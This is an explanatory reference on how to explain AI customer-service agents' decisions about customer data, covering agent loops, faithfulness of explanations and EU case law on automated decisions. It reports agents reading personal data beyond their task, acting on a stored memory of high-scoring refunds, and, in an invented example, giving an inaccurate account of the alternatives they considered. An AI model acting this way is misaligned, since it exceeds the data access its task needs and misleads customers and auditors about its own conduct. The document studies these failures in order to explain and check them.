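# Explaining what AI agents decide about customer data: key factors and alternatives

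## What does an agent decide about customer data?

Many companies now use AI agents to handle customers' requests. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read data and take actions as well as reply in text. An agent at a bank, a shop or a phone company can look up an order, open a payment record, issue a refund or close an account, often without staff watching. Customers, employees, auditors and regulators then ask why the agent opened a record or took an action, which facts mattered, and what else it could have done.

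In ordinary software, an engineer can usually point to the rule that produced a result. A language model computes its output from billions of numerical parameters and the text it is given, and no line of code corresponds to "decline this customer". Here, an agent "decides" something when its output determines which of several possible actions happens. The word doesn't imply deliberation or intent.

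### The phone-plan example

This reference uses one invented case throughout. A phone company puts an agent in its customer chat and gives it five tools. The agent can read a customer's account, her call records, or her payment history, change her plan, or refer her to staff. A customer asks for a cheaper plan. The agent reads her account and then her payment history, finds two late payments, and declines her request.

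One question is why the agent opened the payment history when the customer had asked about the price of her plan. Another is why it declined rather than referring her to staff. The second question calls for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?"

The case is invented but realistic. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes a telecom agent that handles overdue bills, suspended lines and plan options. Its written policy requires it to deny requests that break the rules and transfer a customer to a human only when the request is outside what the agent can do.

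### How an agent works, one step at a time

Each step begins with the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start of a chat, the context consists of the company's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. It can be long; the paper *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) reports that the telecom policy in τ²-Bench has 3,715 words, in addition to 13 tools. Any sentence in the context might affect what the agent does.

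From the context, the model typically writes some reasoning text, also called chain of thought, and then produces either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, with the tool's name and the details it needs, such as an account number. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only makes the request. The developer's code usually runs the function, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then produces its next output from the longer context, and the loop continues until it stops requesting tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies.

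The whole sequence, from instructions to final reply, is a run. In the example it has three steps:

1. The context holds the company's instructions, the five tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model outputs a call to read her account.
2. The company's software adds the account record to the context. The model outputs a call to read her payment history.
3. The software adds the payment history, with its two late payments. The model outputs a reply that declines the request, and the loop ends.

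*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(· | Hₜ), where the history Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) contains every observation o and every earlier action a. Observations include the first instructions and all tool results, and actions include reasoning text as well as tool calls. The agent's own choices therefore become inputs to its later ones. If step 2 had gone differently, the late payments would never have entered the context and could not have influenced the reply. The contents of her call records cannot have influenced it either, because the agent did not open them.

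In long runs, the software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary to save space, as Codex does once the text passes a set length. The context an agent has when it makes a decision can therefore differ from the full conversation. The company may also not receive the agent's reasoning text. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model always reasons before it answers, but the reasoning text returned to the developer is empty by default.

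### Why the same request can end differently

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The same context can therefore lead to different reasoning text, a different tool call or a different reply.

Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but in practice outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. A customer's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many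 other people are using the service. In an agent, small differences can also grow from step to step. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports agents that, given the same task again, called entirely different tools or gave users contradictory information.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs by giving six models 19 tasks and running each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs of the same task was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details inside the tool calls. For vague requests, such as help in preparing for tomorrow's meetings, these figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps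 60% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones. Still, "I would like a cheaper plan" is also a vague request, and the agent chose to open the payment history at the second step, so that choice may vary between runs too.

The refusal the customer received is then one of several responses the same context could have produced. The question "what else could the agent have done?" can therefore refer either to what the tools and permissions allowed at that moment (the available alternatives) or to what the agent does in a fair share of reruns from the same point (the probable alternatives). Referral to staff was certainly available, but only reruns can show whether it was probable.

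### Four kinds of decision

In most runs, an agent first decides whether to open a record, and agents often open more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,182 test cases in which a narrow request for data was enough to finish the task. All ten agents tested took in personal data beyond the task, in 7% to 52% of cases. Agents that finished more tasks tended to take in more, but agents with similar completion rates could still differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 each completed about 86% of tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 read out-of-scope data in 52% of cases and GPT-5.1 did so in 21%. Newer models may have higher or lower rates.

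Zhang and colleagues count an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. By that test, the payment history was necessary if the phone company's policy makes a plan change depend on payment record. Otherwise it was excessive, even if it was useful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses the term "data overreach" for cases such as an agent reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which may well help but which nobody asked for.

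The agent then chooses a tool. The model sees each tool's name, description and list of accepted details, but not its code, and small differences in this text can strongly affect the choice. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models pairs of email tools that did the same job. When one tool had a field named "recipient_id" and the other had "to", the models chose the first tool only 1–10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver" instead, they chose it about half the time. When tools differed only in their names, models often took whichever came first in the list. When only one tool could meet an explicit requirement, all five models picked it. The phone company's five tools do different jobs, so wording probably matters less there. But if the account record and the payment history both show an unpaid balance, the agent's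 choice between them could depend on wording or list order, which no customer would recognise as a reason.

The third decision is which action to take, and it can depend on how a tool presents information. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a named person's reservation when two reservations matched. When the search displayed one reservation and indicated the other only in a count, 23 of 36 earlier agents cancelled in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only 6 did. The researchers controlled what the search returned, so the display caused the difference. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested always opened the second reservation after seeing a count and never cancelled. When nothing signalled a second match, those models cancelled in at least 93% of runs.

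The customer's claims also affect what an agent does. In another of their tasks, agents had to act on a record that the user sometimes said was empty, although a count in the record showed it wasn't. Adding the user's claim cut the share of runs in which earlier agents acted from 67% to 28%. Information from outside the conversation can also influence an agent. Qian and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that immediately issues a refund when a user asks about a delayed parcel. Their analysis suggests that the agent was influenced by a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

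Finally, the agent can hold back or refer the matter to a person. This decision is easy to miss because it often leaves no record of its own. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an agent takes is also a choice not to ask for guidance. In the phone-plan run, the agent wrote a reply, and no event records that it did not refer her to a person.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out when an agent should refer a decision to staff. Suppose the agent is right with probability p, a mistake costs E, and a referral costs R in staff time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so the agent should refer the decision when that exceeds R, or equivalently when p is below 1 − R/E. If a mistake costs four times as much as a referral, the agent should refer any decision it is less than 75% likely to get right.

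They then told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and measured the accuracy at which each model began to act more often than it referred the case to a person. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53%, and GPT-5-nano, from the same company, at 91%. Neither the size of a model nor its design predicted its threshold. These are small or older models, but the result suggests an answer to the customer's second question. She might have reached a member of staff if the phone company had chosen a different model.

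The company's instructions matter too. Under a rule like the one in τ²-Bench, a refusal on policy grounds counts as handling the request, so there is nothing left to refer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work on customer records, notes that the same model can also behave differently with other tools or another way of routing requests. An explanation therefore has to cover the behaviour of the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, not just the model.

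### Who asks, and what they need to know

The customer wants to know what in her record counted against her, whether it is correct, and what she could do about it. If her bank caused one of the late payments, she can object only if she knows that the payments mattered. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, notes in *Data protection and privacy risks* that people have a right to be told about important automated decisions, to contest them and to ask for a human to step in. It also stresses that the organisation stays responsible for what its agent does with personal data.

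To decide whether to overturn the refusal, an employee handling her complaint needs to know what information the agent had, which part of the policy applied, and whether the agent missed anything, such as a note in the account about the bank's error. A general description of how the model works would not help him.

An auditor cares less about this one customer than about whether the agent had a good reason to open payment histories at all, how often it does so, and whether the company can prove it. The ICO expects organisations to justify an agent's access to each kind of data, and does not accept that the data might be useful one day as a justification. It also says that when agents document their own decisions, the documentation must be readable, verifiable and accurate.

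Whether an answer is adequate depends partly on who is asking. "Your last two payments were late" may be all the customer needs, but it is almost useless to the engineer, who wants to know what to change. She needs to know whether a sentence in the instructions or a tool description led the agent to the payment history, so that she can change the right one. She also needs to know how often the agent would decline in the same situation, because a fault that appears in one run out of fifty needs a different fix from one that appears every time.

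### Faithful and plausible explanations

All four of them need the answer to be true, but an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without describing what happened. If the customer were told that the agent declined because of two late payments, she would probably believe it, since the payments are in her record and companies do care about late payments.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. If an agent refuses to change a customer's plan and cites "two late payments", that explanation is faithful if the agent would have made the change had she paid on time. It is unfaithful if the agent would have refused anyway, perhaps because the description of the plan-change tool mentions only upgrades. The customer would see the same explanation and react the same way in both cases.

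A post-hoc explanation is one that the agent or someone else produces after the decision. If the customer writes back to ask why she was refused, the agent's answer is post-hoc. Her question is added to the context and the model samples new text, as it does for any other message. Nothing in this process checks the new text against the computation that led to the refusal.

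## What makes an explanation of such a decision adequate?

A faithful explanation can still be useless. "Declining was the most probable reply" is true of most refusals the phone company's agent makes, so it doesn't help the customer understand why the agent refused her request. Philosophers have studied what else a good explanation needs, and much of their work applies to AI agents.

### Why this rather than that

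In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that people normally explain a fire by citing the spark, even though oxygen also caused it. Which cause explains an event can also depend on who is asking. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may cite the government's failure to store food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves explains why India had one when other countries did not. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact, and the event it is compared with the foil.

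David Lewis proposed explaining such a contrast by citing something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. In his example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would meet this condition even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, and then it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton instead looks for a cause that is present in the case of the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil, much as one would in a controlled experiment.

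The customer might ask why the agent refused her a cheaper plan but gave her sister one. Her two late payments explain this only if her sister paid on time. Lipton concedes that his account is incomplete. Real cases usually differ in several ways, and the account works smoothly only when both cases actually happened. The question "why did it decline rather than refer me to staff?" has no second case, because the agent ran only once. Someone has to create the comparison, for example by running the agent again.

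People also explain things by contrast in everyday life, according to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. But they rarely state the foil. "Why did you turn me down?" could mean "rather than approve my request", "rather than refer me", or "rather than offer me something in between". Reading it as "rather than not turn me down" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Whoever answers the customer will sometimes have to ask what she expected.

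### What counts as a key factor

To find what made the difference, we need to define a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the interventionist account, developed by the philosopher James Woodward among others. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention changes C in a way that can affect E only through C, as in a randomized experiment. A good explanation then lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different, and leaves out irrelevant facts. For example, a man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. In the same way, the late payments don't explain a refusal if the agent refuses everyone.

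The reference to probability matters for agents because an agent can act differently in the same context. A factor is therefore key if changing it would have changed the decision or made it much less likely. Let P(a | x) be the probability that the agent takes action a in context x, and let x′ be the same context with one factor changed. The factor's effect is P(a | x) − P(a | x′), which can be estimated from reruns. The table gives invented results for the phone-plan case, with 100 reruns of the last step in each row.

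| Context | Declines | Refers to staff | Changes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| Both payments on time | 12 | 6 | 82 |
| Rule limiting referrals removed | 25 | 71 | 4 |
| Customer's greeting removed | 71 | 25 | 4 |

The late payments are a key factor, but the greeting is not. Without the late payments, the share of refusals falls by 60 percentage points. When the payments are on time, the agent mostly changes the customer's plan, and it refers her less often than when they are late. The late payments therefore explain why the agent declined rather than changed her plan, but not why it declined rather than referred her. The rule limiting referrals explains that, and she would not find this rule in her own record.

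It helps to distinguish contrastive explanations, which say why one outcome occurred rather than another, from counterfactual ones, which describe how a small change to the input would change the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate the two, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If the agent could only approve or decline, anything that stopped it declining would make it approve. If it could also refer the customer to a person, "you would not have been refused if you had paid on time" would be true but wouldn't explain why it declined instead of referring them.

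Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the company's policy bars plan changes after any late payment in the past six months. Correcting one of the customer's two late payments would change nothing, so neither counts as a key factor by itself. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause, as Miller summarizes it, handles this case. It has three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
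2. With some other values for the events that make up the cause, the outcome would not have happened.
3. The cause contains no irrelevant events.

The two late payments together meet all three conditions, so a key factor can be a set of facts. If the customer's bank caused only one of the late payments, correcting that entry won't get her the plan, but she could think it might if the only explanation she gets is "late payments".

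The formal definitions are still in dispute. Miller later based a definition of contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) reports that Halpern and Pearl's definition gives counterintuitive results in many standard examples, and that Miller's inherits and even amplifies its problems. The paper proposes two repaired versions of Miller's definition. A company that uses software to search for key factors should therefore know which definition the software applies, especially where several facts would each have been enough to produce the decision.

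### Why a complete list of causes explains badly

Reporting everything that contributed to the decision does not explain it adequately, as Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows. Suppose the owner learns every cause of the smoke and every law of nature involved. Many of those causes also make the car run normally, so removing one at random may just stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

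An agent's refusal has many causes, including the tool descriptions, the policy, the account record and the model's billions of parameters. Nearly all of them also contribute when the agent approves a request. Miller distinguishes causal attribution, which is identifying the causes, from explanation, which also involves selecting the few that matter to the person asking and communicating them. He argues that showing someone a chain of causes is not an explanation, because most people could not interpret it.

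The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related problem that Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise for the interventionist account. If explanations are better when they answer more what-if questions, the most detailed explanation should always be the best. For an agent, this would favour an account of individual parameters over "your payments were late". The objection seems right that a definition of cause can't settle how much detail to include, but we can use the foil to decide, by leaving out everything that would have been the same either way.

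An explanation can also be adequate without explaining the causes it cites. Lipton points out in his earlier paper *Contrastive Explanation* that we can know the cause of an event without knowing what caused that cause. The late payments can explain the refusal even if nobody at the phone company knows why the payments were late.

### Cause and justification

Finding the cause of an action does not show that the action was right. In the definition Miller adopts, a justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily describe how it came about. Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who finds a similar ambiguity in the word "why", which can mean "how come?" or "what for?". For example, planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because people want them to roll.

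When an agent opens a customer's payment history, an adequate explanation has to answer both "How come?" and "What for?" The first answer identifies what in the context led the agent to the record, such as an unpaid balance on the account or a tool description that mentioned plan requests. The second explains why the agent needed the payment history for its purpose and couldn't have used less data. If the account record already had a field showing whether the customer was in good standing, the agent could have applied the policy without seeing the date and amount of every payment.

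The two answers need different tests. To find the cause, we change something in the context and see whether the agent still opens the record. To test the justification, we remove the record and see whether the agent can still do the task correctly. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang et al.) defines necessary data this way. If the agent is instructed to "always check payment history", the cause is clear, but the access may still be excessive, in which case the company should change the instructions. Or the agent may have picked the tool because it came first in the list, and the access was justified only because the policy happened to require that record. The same habit could lead the agent to open payment histories for customers who only want to know about coverage abroad.

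A justification also has to rest on what was in the context before the agent opened the record. The two late payments can't justify opening the payment history, because the agent found them only by opening it.

The company has to supply the justification, since it sets the purpose. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), guidance from the UK regulator and the national institute for data science, says that people who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should get one from those accountable for an AI system. It adds that accountable organisations must be able to show that they comply with data protection principles, including data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. When a customer asks what caused an agent to open their payment history, the agent may give a justification instead, such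 as "I opened your payment history to check whether you qualify". That could be a good reason to open the record and still have nothing to do with why the agent opened it.

### Available, probable and stated alternatives

Available alternatives are the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Probable alternatives are the actions it takes in a fair share of reruns. Stated alternatives are the actions it says it considered.

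Suppose the customer asks the agent what other options it considered, and it answers that it thought about changing her plan anyway and about offering her a discount. The company has given it no way to offer discounts. With the rerun results above, and with "a fair share" set at one rerun in ten, the three lists look like this:

| Action | Available | Probable | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer her to staff | Yes | Yes (24 in 100) | No |
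| Change her plan | Yes | No (4 in 100) | Yes |
| Offer a discount | No | No | Yes |
| Read her call records | Yes | No (0 in 100) | No |

No action appears on all three lists. The agent left out the only probable alternative and listed one that it could not have carried out. If the customer relied on its answer, she would not learn that a member of staff might have looked at her case.

Changing her plan counts as available even though the policy forbids it, because nothing in the company's software would have blocked the call, and an auditor would want to know that. The cut-off for "probable" is a choice, and a rare action can still matter when many customers are involved. If 50,000 customers were in her position, an agent that changes the plan in 4% of runs would break the policy about 2,000 times.

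The answer also depends on the step at which the reruns begin. Once the agent has read the payment history, it can no longer decide without it, but one step earlier it could have replied using only the account record. Explaining why the agent refused and why it opened the payment history therefore requires separate sets of reruns, even though both happened in the same conversation.

### Tests for an explanation

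The US government's standards agency, NIST, has published a general set of requirements. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
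- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The third is close to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was correct. An agent can accurately explain why it wrongly refused a customer, or give a false reason for a correct refusal.

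These principles need some additions for decisions about customer data. An explanation should accurately reflect how the agent made the decision, show why it chose that option over another, and leave out details only where this doesn't mislead. It should also be understandable, checkable and clear about uncertainty.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to test. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can't test it at all, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. When people rate an explanation, they measure how plausible it is. So if an employee finds the agent's reason convincing, that is no evidence that it is the real one. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare an explanation with the reasons people think a model ought to use. The phone company's policy may make late payments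 relevant, but that doesn't show that the agent relied on them.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be inadequate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

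What remains is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

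The second assumption would let an auditor compare two customers with nearly identical records and identical refusals. If the agent attributes one refusal to late payments and the other to the customer's location, at least one explanation is suspect. The third assumption underlies tests that delete the supposedly important parts of the input to see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse it. The rule about any late payment in six months shows how it can fail, because the effect of one late payment depends on whether there is another.

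They also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will be wrong for some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. For example, the phone company might report that the stated reason was a key factor in 90 of 100 tested refusals of plan changes, which is more useful than claiming that its agent's explanations are faithful in general.

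An explanation that is accurate in every detail may be hard to understand. Phillips and colleagues accept this trade-off and give the example of a tornado warning, which omits the forecasters' reasons but gets people to act quickly. They also cite research that people find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it didn't do something else. The advice to answer contrastive questions is often compatible with this finding, because the answer can be put positively. For example, "The agent treated your request as one it could settle itself" explains why it didn't refer the customer to staff.

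An explanation may leave out details if knowing them would not change what the reader does. Telling the customer about her late payments without saying that either one was enough for the decision would be misleading, because she might spend weeks disputing one when the other would still lead to the same result.

An explanation is checkable if someone else could discover that it is wrong. A customer can check "your March and April payments arrived nine and twelve days late" against her bank statements, whereas "your payment history" gives her no specific claim to check. But her statements can only show whether the payments were late. Someone would have to rerun the agent with different payment dates to confirm that the late payments led to the refusal.

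Uncertainty is harder to communicate. Miller concludes from the research that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause accompanies them, so "The agent declines 72% of such requests" would be a poor answer on its own. But giving the late payments as the reason would mislead the customer if it implied that refusal was inevitable, because the agent refers about a quarter of identical requests to staff. She should hear the cause first and then that the outcome could have been different, which gives her a reason to ask for a review.

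### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Even with a test based on the model's behaviour, there may be no single verdict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Let s(x) be the model's score for its decision on input x, such as the probability of declining, and let R be the set of factors that the explanation names. Three of the criteria are:

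- **Comprehensiveness:** s(x) − s(x without R). If the named factors matter, removing them should lower the score, so higher is better.
- **Sufficiency:** s(x) − s(R alone). If the named factors are enough, the score should hardly fall when everything else is removed, so lower is better.
- **Infidelity:** for explanations that give each factor a number, the average squared gap between the change in score those numbers predict and the actual change. Lower is better.

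Shanklin and colleagues build a small model with four inputs and three competing explanations of one output. Each explanation ranks first on only one criterion.

The phone-plan case shows how this can happen. In the reruns, removing the late payments lowers the probability of declining from 0.72 to 0.12, so "late payments" scores well on comprehensiveness. Suppose we instead keep the late payments and remove everything else, including the policy that makes them relevant, and the agent declines only 10 times in 100. The probability of declining has then dropped by 0.62, so the explanation scores badly on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because the late payments were needed for the refusal but were not enough to produce it.

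To compare such criteria, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and find that they differ in these choices. Some test whether the explanation's numbers predict changes in the model's score, some whether changing the named factors changes that score, and others whether the named factors alone are enough to maintain it.

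They conclude that the criteria all treat an explanation as faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but that this idea is incomplete. A claim must be definite before its accuracy can be judged, and "late payments" could mean that the payments were necessary, that they were sufficient, or that they mattered more than anything else. This diagnosis is convincing for the criteria they examine. But the form they propose allows only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation would disagree about what faithfulness is, and choosing a comparison would not settle that disagreement. The paper also deals with models that score a single input, whereas an agent's decision may depend on several earlier steps.

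Its case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It switches each factor from the applicant's value to the reference value, one at a time and in every possible order. A factor's contribution is the average change in the score when that factor switches, and the notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

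The choice of reference profile, with which the applicant is compared, remains open. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant failed to qualify rather than how she differs from an excellent customer. Likewise, if the phone company's policy tolerates one late payment, "one late payment too many" explains the refusal better than a comparison with someone who has paid on time for ten years.

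The other choice concerns factors that act together, where the method can select misleading reasons. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Past missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect evenly, so the first two factors get 2 points each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the applications. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

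Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example, but it would fail where either of two factors is enough for a penalty, since correcting one would then appear to do nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice unresolved. For customer-data decisions, this suggests that a short list of reasons should show when two facts worked together and when either would have been enough, which a ranking of separate factors can't do.

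### Can one standard serve everyone?

The customer, the employee, the auditor and the engineer ask different kinds of question, which fit fairly well into a classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that Miller describes. The customer, and the employee who handles her complaint, compare two outcomes in one case when they ask why the agent declined rather than referred her. An auditor may compare cases, asking why the agent opened this customer's payment history and not another's. An engineer may compare times, asking why it opens payment histories now when it didn't last month. Van Bouwel and Weber also include questions that make no comparison and require an unbroken chain of causes as an answer, as when an auditor wants to reconstruct a whole run.

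No single text could answer all of these questions well, and Phillips and colleagues likewise hold that no explanation suits every audience. The evidence has to vary too, because one set of reruns may answer the customer's question, but the auditor needs results from many customers. Miller argues that the people who know a model best are not well placed to judge which explanations help everyone else, which makes engineers poor judges of what a customer will understand.

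Even a single document can have conflicting purposes. According to Shanklin and colleagues, US credit notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders reveal the basis of their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. The factor that contributed most to a refusal may not be the one an applicant could most usefully correct.

An explanation must be faithful whoever reads it. The company can choose a different foil and level of detail for each reader, but every answer has to agree with the same evidence about what the agent did.

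## What must a company tell the customer by law?

Most of the laws that could apply to an agent's refusal require the company to give the customer reasons. Several apply only if the decision seriously affected her and no person took a real part in it. None clearly requires the company to tell her what else the agent could have done.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case also began with a phone company. A mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known as CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to give her meaningful information about how it had used her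 data. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data counted equally towards it, which was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

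The ruling did not get her an explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, rejected her application on the ground that the company had already met its duty, although the company had sent her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
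- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value she received on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check because the company's explanation was implausible. The score it had shown CK indicated very good credit, but the real assessment had led the operator to refuse her a €10 contract.

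The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court noted that the word for "meaningful" in other languages can mean useful, relevant or important, and treated these meanings as complementary. It reasoned that a person needs this information to use her rights under Article 22 to give her view of such a decision and contest it, because she can't do either effectively if she doesn't understand the reasons. The Court concluded that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when the company used her data to reach the result.

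The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, so restating the company's policy would not be enough. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so "Nobody knows why a language model does anything" would be a poor defence.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For an agent, these would be the model's parameters and a complete record of the run. A company that provided both would still not meet the legal requirement, because it has to describe the process so that the customer can understand which of her data the agent used.

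The Court suggested that for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find a simpler, counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the company tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In the invented reruns of the phone-plan case, the agent mostly changed the customer's plan when both payments were on time, so the company could tell her that paying on time would probably have got her the plan. Anyone with a fixed scoring formula can calculate such a result, but with an agent, someone has to run it again and report a probability. The Court offered this method as one that a national court might accept for profiling, not as a rule for all automated decisions. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that such information "could" be appropriate.

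The Court also addressed the contradictory score. If the company had withheld the real profile, CK could obtain it under her ordinary right to access her data. The company would then have to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had shown her.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let a person check that it is true. The Court of Justice did not answer this separately. It held that the explanation must describe what really happened and that the right of access lets the customer check her own data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. When an agent refuses a customer, though, she can't tell from her own data what made it refuse. A data protection authority can investigate further, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from the company.

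Austrian law generally denied access to information when that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. The phone company could argue that its agent's instructions, including the rule that limits referrals, are a trade secret, but the authority or a court would decide whether the customer may see them.

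### Which steps of a run count as decisions?

Article 15(1)(h), the right CK relied on, requires meaningful information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 generally prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The words "at least" could allow for a wider duty, but the Court's ruling concerns decisions within Article 22.

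In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court had already considered what counts as a decision. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The agency said that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

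The same reasoning should apply when an agent recommends a refusal and an employee approves nearly all of its recommendations. It should also apply when one agent rates a customer and another acts on the rating, even if different companies run the two agents.

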